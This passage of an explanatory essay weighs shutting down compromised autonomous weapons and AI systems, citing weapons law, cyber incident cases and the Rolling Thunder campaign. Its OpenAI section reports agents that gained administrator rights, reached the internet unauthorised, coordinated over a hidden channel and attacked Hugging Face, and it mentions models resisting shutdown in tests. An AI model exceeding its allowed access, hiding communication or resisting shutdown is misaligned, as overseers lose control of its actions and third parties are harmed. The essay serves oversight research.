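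During the group's last week, the draft still included the ability to deactivate a weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep it. The group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it, and it no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the elements that were kept or those that were cut.

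Even if the clause survived, it would not oblige anyone to switch anything off. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, discussing two measures in the draft that contained the word "can". The ICRC explained that a user must be able to do the things listed, but need not do them. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate went further, saying that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

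In the same transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or main function. On that reading, restricting a system wouldn't take it outside the rules. An air-defence battery that can fire on its own remains an autonomous weapon even when its crew has set it to require permission before firing.

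In November, a review conference of all the convention's members considered what to do with the report, but ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, Russia led the opposition to a stronger mandate, the United States was also reluctant, and China was among the states open to a new protocol. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* gives 2028 as the target date. An international duty to build autonomous weapons with an off switch is therefore unlikely before then, and states may settle for one that isn't binding.

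### Calling off an attack

Existing law focuses on attacks. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection. The same applies if the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law found that every side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

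The protocol counts violence in defence as an attack, so the rule covers the port's drones when they intercept intruders. But the rule doesn't always require the officer to shut down the whole system. If one drone turns towards a passenger ferry, the officer has to call off that drone's attack. She may do so by locking its weapon or sending it home, and the other 39 drones can keep working. If she can't tell which drone will turn next, or can't reach any of them separately, stopping the whole swarm may be the only way to comply.

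An alarm on the server is a harder case, because a possible intruder doesn't make it apparent that any particular target is civilian. But another part of Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. An officer who no longer trusts the program's radar picture therefore has a legal reason to check each target against another radar, which in practice means restricting the system.

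Article 58 also gives her a reason to hesitate before switching the drones off. It requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. This general duty doesn't forbid grounding the port's drones, and it would be hard to read it that way if the enemy controlled them. But if a raid is on its way and the alarm is probably false, civilians in the port are safer with the drones in the air.

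Article 57 depends on someone being able to notice a mistake and act on it before the weapon hits. Suppose a port drone flying at 50 metres a second picks a target 500 metres away. The officer has ten seconds to see the choice, recognise that it's wrong and get a command through. She might manage it for one drone, but not for 20 attacking at once.

When the United Kingdom joined the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. That limit is sensible for a gunner who has already fired a shell. But it could reward a state for building autonomous weapons too fast for anyone to stop, because the duty would then apply to nobody.

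Delegates in Geneva debated a proposed clause that would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that a person defending against threats that arrive within seconds is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. But the law does require people to control the weapon's *effects*, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

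If the ICRC is right, people who use a weapon that is too fast to stop must set tighter limits on it before launch, and they can't lawfully use it if no limits would make its effects predictable enough. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. If a commander had two equally effective drones and only one could receive an abort command, she would find it hard to justify sending the other into a city. But she might argue that the drone with the receiver is less effective if the enemy could use the receiver to stop it.

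### Acting against another state's system

Before a war starts, a state that finds a rival's cyber agent in its power grid can block or delete it on its own territory without asking the rival. But switching off the server that directs the agent may violate the rival's sovereignty if the server is in the rival's territory, though governments disagree about whether every such intrusion breaks international law. If the shutdown would break international law, the state needs a legal justification for it.

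The usual legal justification is that the state is taking a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act meant to press another state to stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. The other state must have broken an obligation first, so a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project merely because it might succeed wouldn't qualify. The response can't involve the use of force or serve as punishment. It must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" and end when the other state complies.

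Countermeasures must also, "as far as possible", allow the state taking them to resume the obligations it has suspended. This favours reversible effects. Suppose the victim can either block the account that controls the agent for 48 hours or wipe the server. If blocking the account would end the attack, that option is much easier to defend than wiping the server, because the victim can unblock the account afterwards. But if the agent would simply switch to another account, this preference doesn't require the victim to choose a measure that will fail.

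Under the articles, the victim should also call on the other state to stop, announce that it intends to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate before it takes them. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, as it often must in a cyberattack. But the articles do not require the victim to try isolating a server before shutting it down.

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, the American law professor Peter Margulies (2020) proposes that courts and other states allow the victim of a cyberattack a "margin of appreciation", a measure of deference about how strong its response should be. He borrows the term from the European Court of Human Rights. He argues that seconds can decide whether a defender stops an intrusion or suffers devastating damage, and that only machines can respond that quickly. If the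 law then judges every response by a strict test of proportionality, in his view, states will hold back and whoever attacks first will have an advantage. He also points to a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over air services, which accepted that judging a countermeasure's proportionality involves approximation.

In return, the victim would have to take feasible precautions:

- *Reconnaissance* means mapping a likely adversary's network in advance, because there may be no time for it during an attack.
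- *Coordination* means relying on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often with a second system watching the first.
- *Repairs* include supplying a software fix to other countries that the response has damaged by accident.
- *Review* means regularly checking how the agents have performed in the field.

Margulies accepts that some of this is a proposal for what the law should become. The law of armed conflict already includes an explicit duty to take feasible precautions. He argues that this duty is only emerging in the law of countermeasures and self-defence, but that a state can already use the precautions it takes as evidence that it acted with care.

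His own account of how autonomous agents fail raises a serious objection. He warns that an agent trained on analyses of likely culprits may learn to attribute attacks to a particular country, such as Iran, even when they came from somewhere else. A margin of appreciation can excuse a response that was somewhat too strong, but not one that hit the wrong country. Under the commission's articles, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk and has no legal basis for them if the country it targets did nothing wrong. A second algorithm will not help much if it learned from the same analyses.

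The need for speed is also greatest at home, where the law is least restrictive. A defender can drop hostile traffic or cut off an infected machine on its own network in milliseconds, and needs no margin of appreciation to do so. Once this has contained the attack, a government often has more time to decide whether to act against systems in another country. Annett and Giordano make the related argument that the delay people introduce can allow more accurate judgement. Margulies's case is strongest when a defender can't contain the attack at home, for example because the agent is already opening circuit breakers at dozens of substations and is controlled from a server abroad.

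### Data centres and loss of function

Once an armed conflict has begun, each side may attack the other's military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy's armed drone nearly always meets both conditions.

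A data centre is normally civilian, but it can become a military objective through its use. If an enemy runs its targeting software there, the part that runs the software contributes to military action. The attacker must still show that disabling that part would bring a definite advantage, which may be doubtful if the software would restart in another city within a minute. The building may also hold hospital records, payment systems and a water utility's control software. The attacker must count the foreseeable civilian harm from losing these and refrain if that harm would be excessive. If it can feasibly disable only the military servers, it may not bomb the whole building, because it has a duty to choose less harmful means.

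Autonomous weapons may face a tighter limit. In Geneva, the ICRC asked states to let these weapons attack only objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, because an object that is military only through its use may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. ICRC (2026) recommends including this limit in any future treaty. Under such a rule, a person could still order an attack on a data centre, but couldn't use an autonomous weapon to carry it out.

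It is also unclear whether the protections against excessive harm cover switching off a server without breaking it, because they apply to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre examine how existing law applies to cyber operations, treats an operation as an attack if it is likely to injure people or damage objects. The experts disagreed about when loss of function counts as damage. Most thought it does if the repair requires replacing physical parts. Some would also include cases that require reinstalling the operating system, and a few thought any loss of function was enough, whatever its cause.

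Governments also disagree about what counts as an attack. France said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to act to restore it. Israel's deputy attorney general argued in 2020 that an attack requires expected physical damage. The ICRC holds that disabling a computer or network in an armed conflict is an attack, whatever the method.

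Suppose an enemy remotely shuts down a shared data centre that serves a hospital and a water utility, and engineers need two days to rebuild the software and get it working again. France considers this an attack, so the enemy must have a military objective and weigh the harm to the hospital and the water utility. Israel would consider it an attack only if the outage could be expected to cause physical damage, for instance at the water plant. Otherwise, the enemy would still owe civilians the vaguer duty of "constant care" under Article 57. Israel's narrower definition makes a reversible shutdown much easier to justify than a bomb, which could encourage states to choose shutdowns instead, but also to shut down civilian services that they would never be allowed to bomb.

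### Does any rule put the milder step first?

Article 57 favours the milder step without requiring anyone to try it first. It requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm and, between targets that offer a similar military advantage, to pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. The commander compares the options before acting. If jamming an enemy swarm's coordinator would work as well as destroying the building that houses it, she should jam it. If she has good reason to think that jamming will fail, she can destroy the building immediately, provided that the expected civilian harm isn't excessive.

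Similarly, a state defending itself against another state may use only force that is necessary and proportionate to stopping the attack. It therefore can't use force if a peaceful alternative would clearly work, but it doesn't have to try alternatives that clearly won't.

The closest thing to a last-resort rule applies when nobody controls the system. Suppose a cyber agent has escaped its owner and is damaging hospitals from rented servers in an uninvolved country. The victim can't take countermeasures against that country, which may have broken no obligation. If the victim breaks into the servers, it may have to plead *necessity*. The International Law Commission allows this plea only if the act was "the only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. According to the commission's commentary,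 the plea fails if other lawful means were available, even if they were more expensive or less convenient.

Before forcing a shutdown, the victim has to ask the cloud company or its government to wipe the servers, if either would agree and could do so in time. If nobody answers and patients are in danger, the victim has a case for shutting the servers down itself, though it may still owe compensation to other customers whose work it interrupted.

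## What does pulling the plug do in real cyber incidents?

Companies often have to decide whether to switch off computers an intruder has broken into, and some have published when they acted and what it cost them. Most of this evidence comes from offices, shops and factories, but some of the newest comes from AI laboratories that had to stop their own agents.

### Disconnect first, power down if you must

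Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, advises victims to disconnect infected machines from the network and to power a machine down only if they can't disconnect it, because a power cut erases evidence in the machine's memory. In CISA's *Ransomware Response Checklist*, isolation comes before any detailed analysis, and responders later copy the disks and memory of a sample of the affected machines.

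CISA therefore prefers isolation to a hard shutdown, and the checklist tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately. CISA also warns that intruders may be reading the victim's messages, so it advises responders to coordinate by phone and disconnect machines at the same time. An intruder who notices one machine go offline may move to others, or trigger the ransomware everywhere before the rest are disconnected.

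The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US agencies, is less specific. Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats containment as a result to achieve, whether through automatic tools or human responders. It sets no order for isolating a machine and powering it down.

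The 2012 edition, which the current guide replaced, was more detailed. It told responders to weigh the likely damage, the need for evidence and the need to keep services running. It also warned that disconnecting a machine can cause damage. Some malware is fail-deadly on a small scale, because it contacts another computer at regular intervals and wipes or encrypts the disk if the contact fails.

NIST has a separate guide, last revised in 2023, for the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and furnaces. It says that containing an attack may mean shutting down an industrial process or cutting communications, and recommends that operators understand how that would affect the plant. For remote sites without permanent staff, it suggests building in a way to shut down or disconnect equipment from a distance.

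### What a power cut does to a computer

Cutting a computer's power soon erases almost everything in its working memory, which holds its running programs, its open connections and sometimes the keys that malware is using. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected hundreds of thousands of computers. A French researcher, Adrien Guinet, found that some of them still held in memory the prime numbers behind the encryption key. His tool could use those numbers to recover the files, but only if nobody had restarted the machine or cut its power.

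However, ransomware can keep encrypting files on a machine that has been disconnected from the network, and cutting the power would save the files it hasn't reached. There may be little time to do this. In 2022, the software company Splunk timed ten kinds of ransomware as they encrypted nearly 100,000 files. The median time was about 43 minutes, and the fastest took less than six. CISA's order of steps in effect accepts losing some files on an infected machine to preserve evidence and protect other machines.

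Responders can sometimes stop a program without losing the evidence in its memory. If the program runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, they can pause the machine and copy its memory. If the port ran its coordinating program this way, the duty officer could do the same, though pausing the program would still stop the coordination.

A power cut also interrupts whatever the machine was doing. A well-designed database logs each change before making it, so it can finish or undo the change after a crash. Many industrial processes can't recover as easily. In an aluminium smelter, electric current keeps the metal molten, and after a few hours without power it starts to solidify inside the cells. Restarting the cells can take months.

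### Five companies that disconnected

The table gives five well-known cases. The costs use different measures, so they don't show which company suffered most.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Return to service | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Its global network, with many plants switching to manual work | Gradual, over several weeks | 550–650 million kroner in the first half of 2019, about $70 million |
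| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline | Restart began after five days | A $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered, plus other losses |
| Marks and Spencer, April 2025 | Online orders and some shop systems | Online orders resumed after 46 days | About £300 million of operating profit, before insurance and savings |
| Co-op, April 2025 | Parts of its IT, which disrupted stock ordering | Stock ordering began to recover after about two weeks | £206 million of sales, and an expected £120 million of profit over the year |
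| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | IT systems and car production | Phased restart began after about five weeks | £196 million in one quarter, and an estimated £1.9 billion for the UK economy |

At about 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control-room employee at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer. The company carried roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. By 6:10 a.m. it had stopped the entire pipeline. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that Colonial did this to keep the malware on its office network from reaching the computers that ran the pipeline. Drivers began panic-buying, and many filling stations ran dry.

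Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached Colonial's pipeline controls. The shutdown may have worked, or it may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the malware would have spread without it. The evidence that Colonial had prepared poorly for restarting is stronger. In 2022, the US pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million and argued that the company's failure to plan for a manual shutdown and restart had made the disruption worse.

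Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, cut its plants off from the network after ransomware hit it overnight on 18–19 March 2019. The company refused to pay a ransom, and staff kept many plants running with printed orders and manual controls, helped by some retired workers who came back. The division that makes aluminium profiles for customers fell to about half its usual output in the first days, while the smelters kept running.

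Hydro's response looks better than Colonial's because it disconnected the computers without stopping most of the physical work. But Hydro had a much stronger reason to keep going, since a smelter can't safely stand idle, while a pipeline can sit full of fuel for days. Hydro also lost far more than a ransom would probably have cost. Still, the comparison suggests that working manually reduces the losses from isolation, if the staff still know how to do it.

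Two British retailers that hackers attacked within weeks of each other provide the closest thing to a comparison between early and late disconnection. Marks and Spencer disclosed its attack on 22 April 2025, after the intruders had used ransomware, and suspended online orders three days later. The Co-op shut down parts of its systems at the end of April. People who claimed to be the hackers complained to the BBC that the Co-op had "yanked their own plug" before they could encrypt anything.

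The Co-op's shelves were short of food for weeks, but the company began to recover sooner than Marks & Spencer and expected to lose less than half as much profit. If the hackers' account is right, disconnecting early probably spared it a long rebuild. It didn't protect the personal data of the Co-op's 6.5 million members, all of which the hackers had already copied.

The evidence that disconnecting early helps is weaker than those figures suggest. Marks and Spencer has a big online clothing business, so weeks without a website hurt it more than they would hurt a chain of food shops. The hackers may also have gone deeper into its network before anyone noticed. The hackers who had just failed to collect a ransom from the Co-op also had a reason to portray its shutdown as self-inflicted damage.

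Jaguar Land Rover's case shows how much a shutdown can cost other companies. The carmaker said on 2 September 2025 that it had proactively shut down its systems, and it began a phased restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers that had no work while car production was stopped. But the company hasn't published an hour-by-hour account, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the intruders and how much from the shutdown. Leaving the systems on might have been cheaper, or it might have let the intruders wreck the factories' software.

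All five cases also became famous because they went badly. A company that disconnects three servers on a Sunday night and reconnects them by morning rarely makes the news, so the public record probably makes early disconnection look more disruptive than it usually is.

### OpenAI stops its agents, restarts them and stops them again

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They attacked another company's computers without a person approving it, so OpenAI's attempts to stop them are a close civilian parallel to stopping a weapons-capable system, although the agents weren't weapons and no enemy controlled them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel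 OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of who stopped what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report describes several chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

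The agents had been exchanging messages through a server that supplied them with software. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the server caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server started, agents had reached the internet again.

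OpenAI had restarted before it understood what it had stopped. Its responders fixed the flaw they knew about, and the rebuild erased the agents' messages. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage didn't realise that the messages existed or why they mattered. The agents most responsible for the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message channel was open, and rebuilding the server didn't change that model.

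The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Activity fell after this partial shutdown, but it didn't end. OpenAI's timeline shows agents collecting more of Hugging Face's passwords and keys that afternoon, and downloading its source code early on 13 July.

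Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face closed the flaws, revoked and replaced stolen credentials, and rebuilt the machines that the attacker had taken over. These steps were targeted, and the disclosure doesn't mention taking the whole platform offline. They worked on Hugging Face's own systems, though most of the attacking agents had already stopped by then. Some of the agents still running treated their refused requests as a temporary fault and waited for the service to come back.

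Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

Hugging Face's lockout couldn't stop agents that were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI didn't yet know that it was the source of the break-in. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network.

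An alarm sounded at OpenAI at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the machines that ran their test environment. The first of those events came two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm, so a stop within two hours might have prevented both, though responders didn't yet know how serious the alarm was.

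OpenAI then moved quickly to harsher measures. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed 311 places where agents had left messages. That day, OpenAI also blocked the ExploitGym test from running, cut the research environment's access to outside networks and told Hugging Face about the connection. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the model family responsible and had locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up each model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that few people had used.

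Even a forced shutdown by the owner took ten days, from the alarm to stopping the last known version. The slow part was working out which versions existed and where they were running, since stopping a program is quick once someone has found it. OpenAI says it is now building a tool to halt tests across the whole company by type of agent or task.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company relied on hindsight to improve the monitors it used to review this incident. If the current system was improved the same way, this incident isn't a fair test of whether it would catch something new.

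### Pausing AI training, and starting again

After the July attack, AI companies also paused work that had not gone wrong. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger controls.

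OpenAI paused only part of its training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and tested them by attacking them. It then trained and tested on a smaller scale while its largest planned run stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained paused.

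The August restart was more cautious than the one on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the same kind of test after repairing a server. This time OpenAI resumed work in stages, delayed the riskier runs longer, and didn't automatically restart even its lower-risk hacking tests. But OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them.

Anthropic made similar distinctions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also briefly stopped its own tests and suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company resumed most reinforcement learning after building an automatic monitor for it. Some high-risk environments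 stayed suspended until a person reviewed them, and others until the monitor was improved.

The full cost of these pauses isn't public. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts as saying that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. OpenAI expects its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. Neither figure includes the value of the lost time.

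Pausing training mostly hurts the company that orders it, because nobody outside is using the unfinished model, but suspending a model already in use also affects its customers. Anthropic's suspension of its newest models in June 2026 frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Anthropic had opened one of those models, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, argued that such access didn't necessarily need restricting yet, because finding a weakness is a long way from carrying out an attack with it.

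### Banning spies while tracing them

Sometimes the people misusing an AI model are customers of the company that runs it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

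The bans were a middle course between one sweeping cutoff and watching without acting. Each ban immediately stopped one account from using Claude, without waiting for a full picture of the campaign. But it could also alert the spies that they had been noticed. CISA advises ransomware victims to disconnect machines together to avoid alerting attackers in this way. Waiting for a complete list of accounts would have kept the spies unaware for longer, but it would also have left the victims exposed for longer. The 2012 NIST guide warned that an intruder left alone while defenders watch may break into more systems.

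Anthropic's report doesn't say how much the group stole during those ten days, so we can't tell from it whether faster or slower bans would have worked better. A ban cuts the spies off from the model, but it leaves the victims to change stolen passwords and close any way back into their networks.

### How far this applies to weapons

The biggest difference is that a company can often spend half an hour finding out what an alarm means before anyone gets hurt, while the duty officer can't. OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after an alarm to make the first stops, and it has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. A port drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 90 kilometres in that half hour.

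Isolation also reduces the danger less when the infected machine is a weapon. An infected office computer mainly endangers other computers through its network connection, so unplugging it contains most of the danger, but an armed drone can still injure or kill people after the officer cuts its connections.

The evidence on the harm a shutdown does is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. Retailers and carmakers lost sales, and insurers, lenders or later customers could make up part of the loss, but nothing can make up for an air defence that was off when missiles arrived. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted a ransom, and there is no sign that they planned to exploit the fuel shortage, whereas an enemy would exploit grounded drones.

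The lessons about copies and restarts apply more directly, because they concern the software rather than the business it serves. If an intruder has changed the port's coordinating program, the same changes may be in the backup server and in the instructions stored on all 40 drones. Replacing the main server and relaunching that night would repeat OpenAI's mistake of 7 July. The officer would need a clean copy of the program from before the break-in, a way to check each drone against it, and a fix for the flaw that let the intruder in. With a raid expected, she may have time to check only a few drones, and would have to choose between launching only those and launching the unchecked ones too.

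## Should a forced shutdown come first or last?

The port's officer must risk either launching too few drones or launching unchecked ones. If she forces a shutdown as soon as there is credible evidence of an intruder and investigates afterwards, she will sometimes ground sound drones during a raid, but if she waits until milder steps have failed or clearly won't work, she will sometimes leave an intruder in control for too long. The arguments for each order come from several fields, and most concern something other than a hacked weapon, such as a bombing campaign or a runaway program.

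### The case for stopping first

A port drone flying at 50 metres a second reaches a ship a kilometre away in 20 seconds, and a technician might take about that long to answer the phone. As long as an intruder can redirect the drones, the attack can come at any point during the investigation, and learning afterwards how the intruder got in won't repair the ship. So if a hard shutdown takes only a few seconds, the officer should order it before she investigates.

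This is a good argument for acting quickly, but not necessarily for a shutdown. Locking the drones' weapons also takes seconds, and the drones can keep flying and tracking. A defender of shutdown can reply that the lock works only if the intruder can't reach it, and that someone can still fly a drone with a locked weapon into a crane or a crowd. Speed therefore favours a hard shutdown mainly when the system has no separate lock or is dangerous even without its weapon.

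The officer also can't rely on what a compromised program reports. Stuxnet fed recorded normal readings to the control system at Natanz while it sabotaged the centrifuges, so operators saw nothing wrong. This kind of deception especially undermines a graduated response, because the officer needs evidence that one step has failed before she takes the next. If the program falsely reports that it has blocked weapons release and she believes it, she won't move on to the harsher steps. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason not to use a stop that needs the system's cooperation.

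The officer should also distrust the alarm, since the intruder may have set it off to make her disarm. She can get some evidence from outside the system. A second radar shows where the drones are, and a guard can count how many have landed. But this evidence shows only what the drones are doing now. A parked drone may hold an instruction to attack a tanker at midnight, which an observer couldn't see. If the officer suspects hidden instructions, cutting the power until someone has checked the software is safer than watching the drones.

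Because all 40 drones run the same software, landing only the one that misbehaves would leave the other 39 open to the same attack.

Applying this reasoning strictly would be disastrous in a war, though, because an air force would ground every aircraft of a type whenever an enemy hacked one, and the enemy could disarm it with a single break-in. A shutdown keeps the intruder from using the flaw while engineers look for it, but it doesn't remove the flaw. During that pause, a port with a second type of drone running different software could keep using those drones, while a port with only one type would lose its whole drone defence.

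Milder steps may also warn the intruder. Suppose the officer blocks one account, then disconnects a network link, then orders the drones to land. An intruder who notices the blocked account has several minutes to plant instructions on the backup server or use the drones before losing them. CISA's advice to disconnect infected machines simultaneously addresses the same danger.

Monitoring is an exception, because a careful defender can watch an intruder without being noticed. She may even find a second way into the network that she would have missed if she had shut the system down immediately. But she can safely keep watching only while the intruder can't do serious harm, so at the port she would need to be sure that the weapons were locked.

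### Rolling Thunder

Military officers have long complained that gradual pressure gives an opponent time to adapt. Their usual example is Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, which began on 2 March 1965 and lasted three years and eight months. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports more than 350,000 combat sorties.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, planned to increase the bombing in steps until North Vietnam's leaders concluded they couldn't take over the South and agreed to negotiate. Kort (2017) explains in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968* that President Lyndon Johnson also wanted to avoid drawing China or the Soviet Union into the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a much heavier start and proposed a quick, devastating attack on 94 targets, according to *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (Huggins, 2000),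 a thesis for a US Air Force school.

The slow start gave North Vietnam time to build up its air defences. It had 1,400 anti-aircraft guns in August 1964 and between 7,000 and 10,000 by the start of 1967, along with more than 200 known sites for the Soviet SA-2 missile. American commanders had asked to bomb the first missile sites before they were finished. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in South Vietnam, recalled that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, dismissed the missiles as a Russian gesture to appease Hanoi. He said officials in Washington thought that sparing the sites would signal to the North Vietnamese not to use the missiles, but North Vietnam then used them against American aircraft.

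Westmoreland had reasons to blame civilians for a war he didn't win, but we don't need to rely on his memory to know that air defences grew. Huggins adds that North Vietnam used pauses in the bombing, which Washington intended as a sign of good faith, to rebuild its defences and send more men and supplies south.

Historians agree that Rolling Thunder failed, but they disagree about whether its gradual pace was the reason. According to Kort, whose own account leans their way, "revisionists" argue that North Vietnam depended on imported weapons, so mining the port of Haiphong and attacking the main railways and roads could have crippled its war effort. They mostly blame Johnson's restrictions for preventing this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* quotes the Air Force historian Wayne Thompson, who wrote that the administration bombed in a way "calculated not to threaten the enemy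 regime's survival".

"Orthodox" historians think heavier bombing would have failed too. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry to destroy, and its leaders were determined to unify Vietnam. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, writes that about 300,000 communist troops in the South needed only 34 tons of outside supplies a day in August 1967. That is roughly 100 grams per soldier, and less than 1% of what North Vietnam imported. He believes no amount of bombing could have stopped so little from getting through. According to Huggins, American aircraft had destroyed nearly all of North Vietnam's industry by the end of the campaign without changing its policy.

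In 1972, President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and heavily bombed the supply lines, and this worked much better. But by then North Vietnam was attacking with more than 100,000 troops, supported by tanks and heavy artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition. So Nixon's success doesn't show that the same attacks would have stopped a guerrilla war in 1965. Gradual pressure has succeeded elsewhere. Huggins considers NATO's air operations over Bosnia, which ended in 1995, a model of how to use it, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia gradually in 1999 before President Slobodan Milošević accepted its terms.

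Johnson wanted to change the minds of North Vietnam's leaders, so his bombing campaign could fail even if every bomb hit its target. But the port's officer doesn't need to change the intruder's mind, because the hacked drones can't fire if she locks their weapons and the locks hold.

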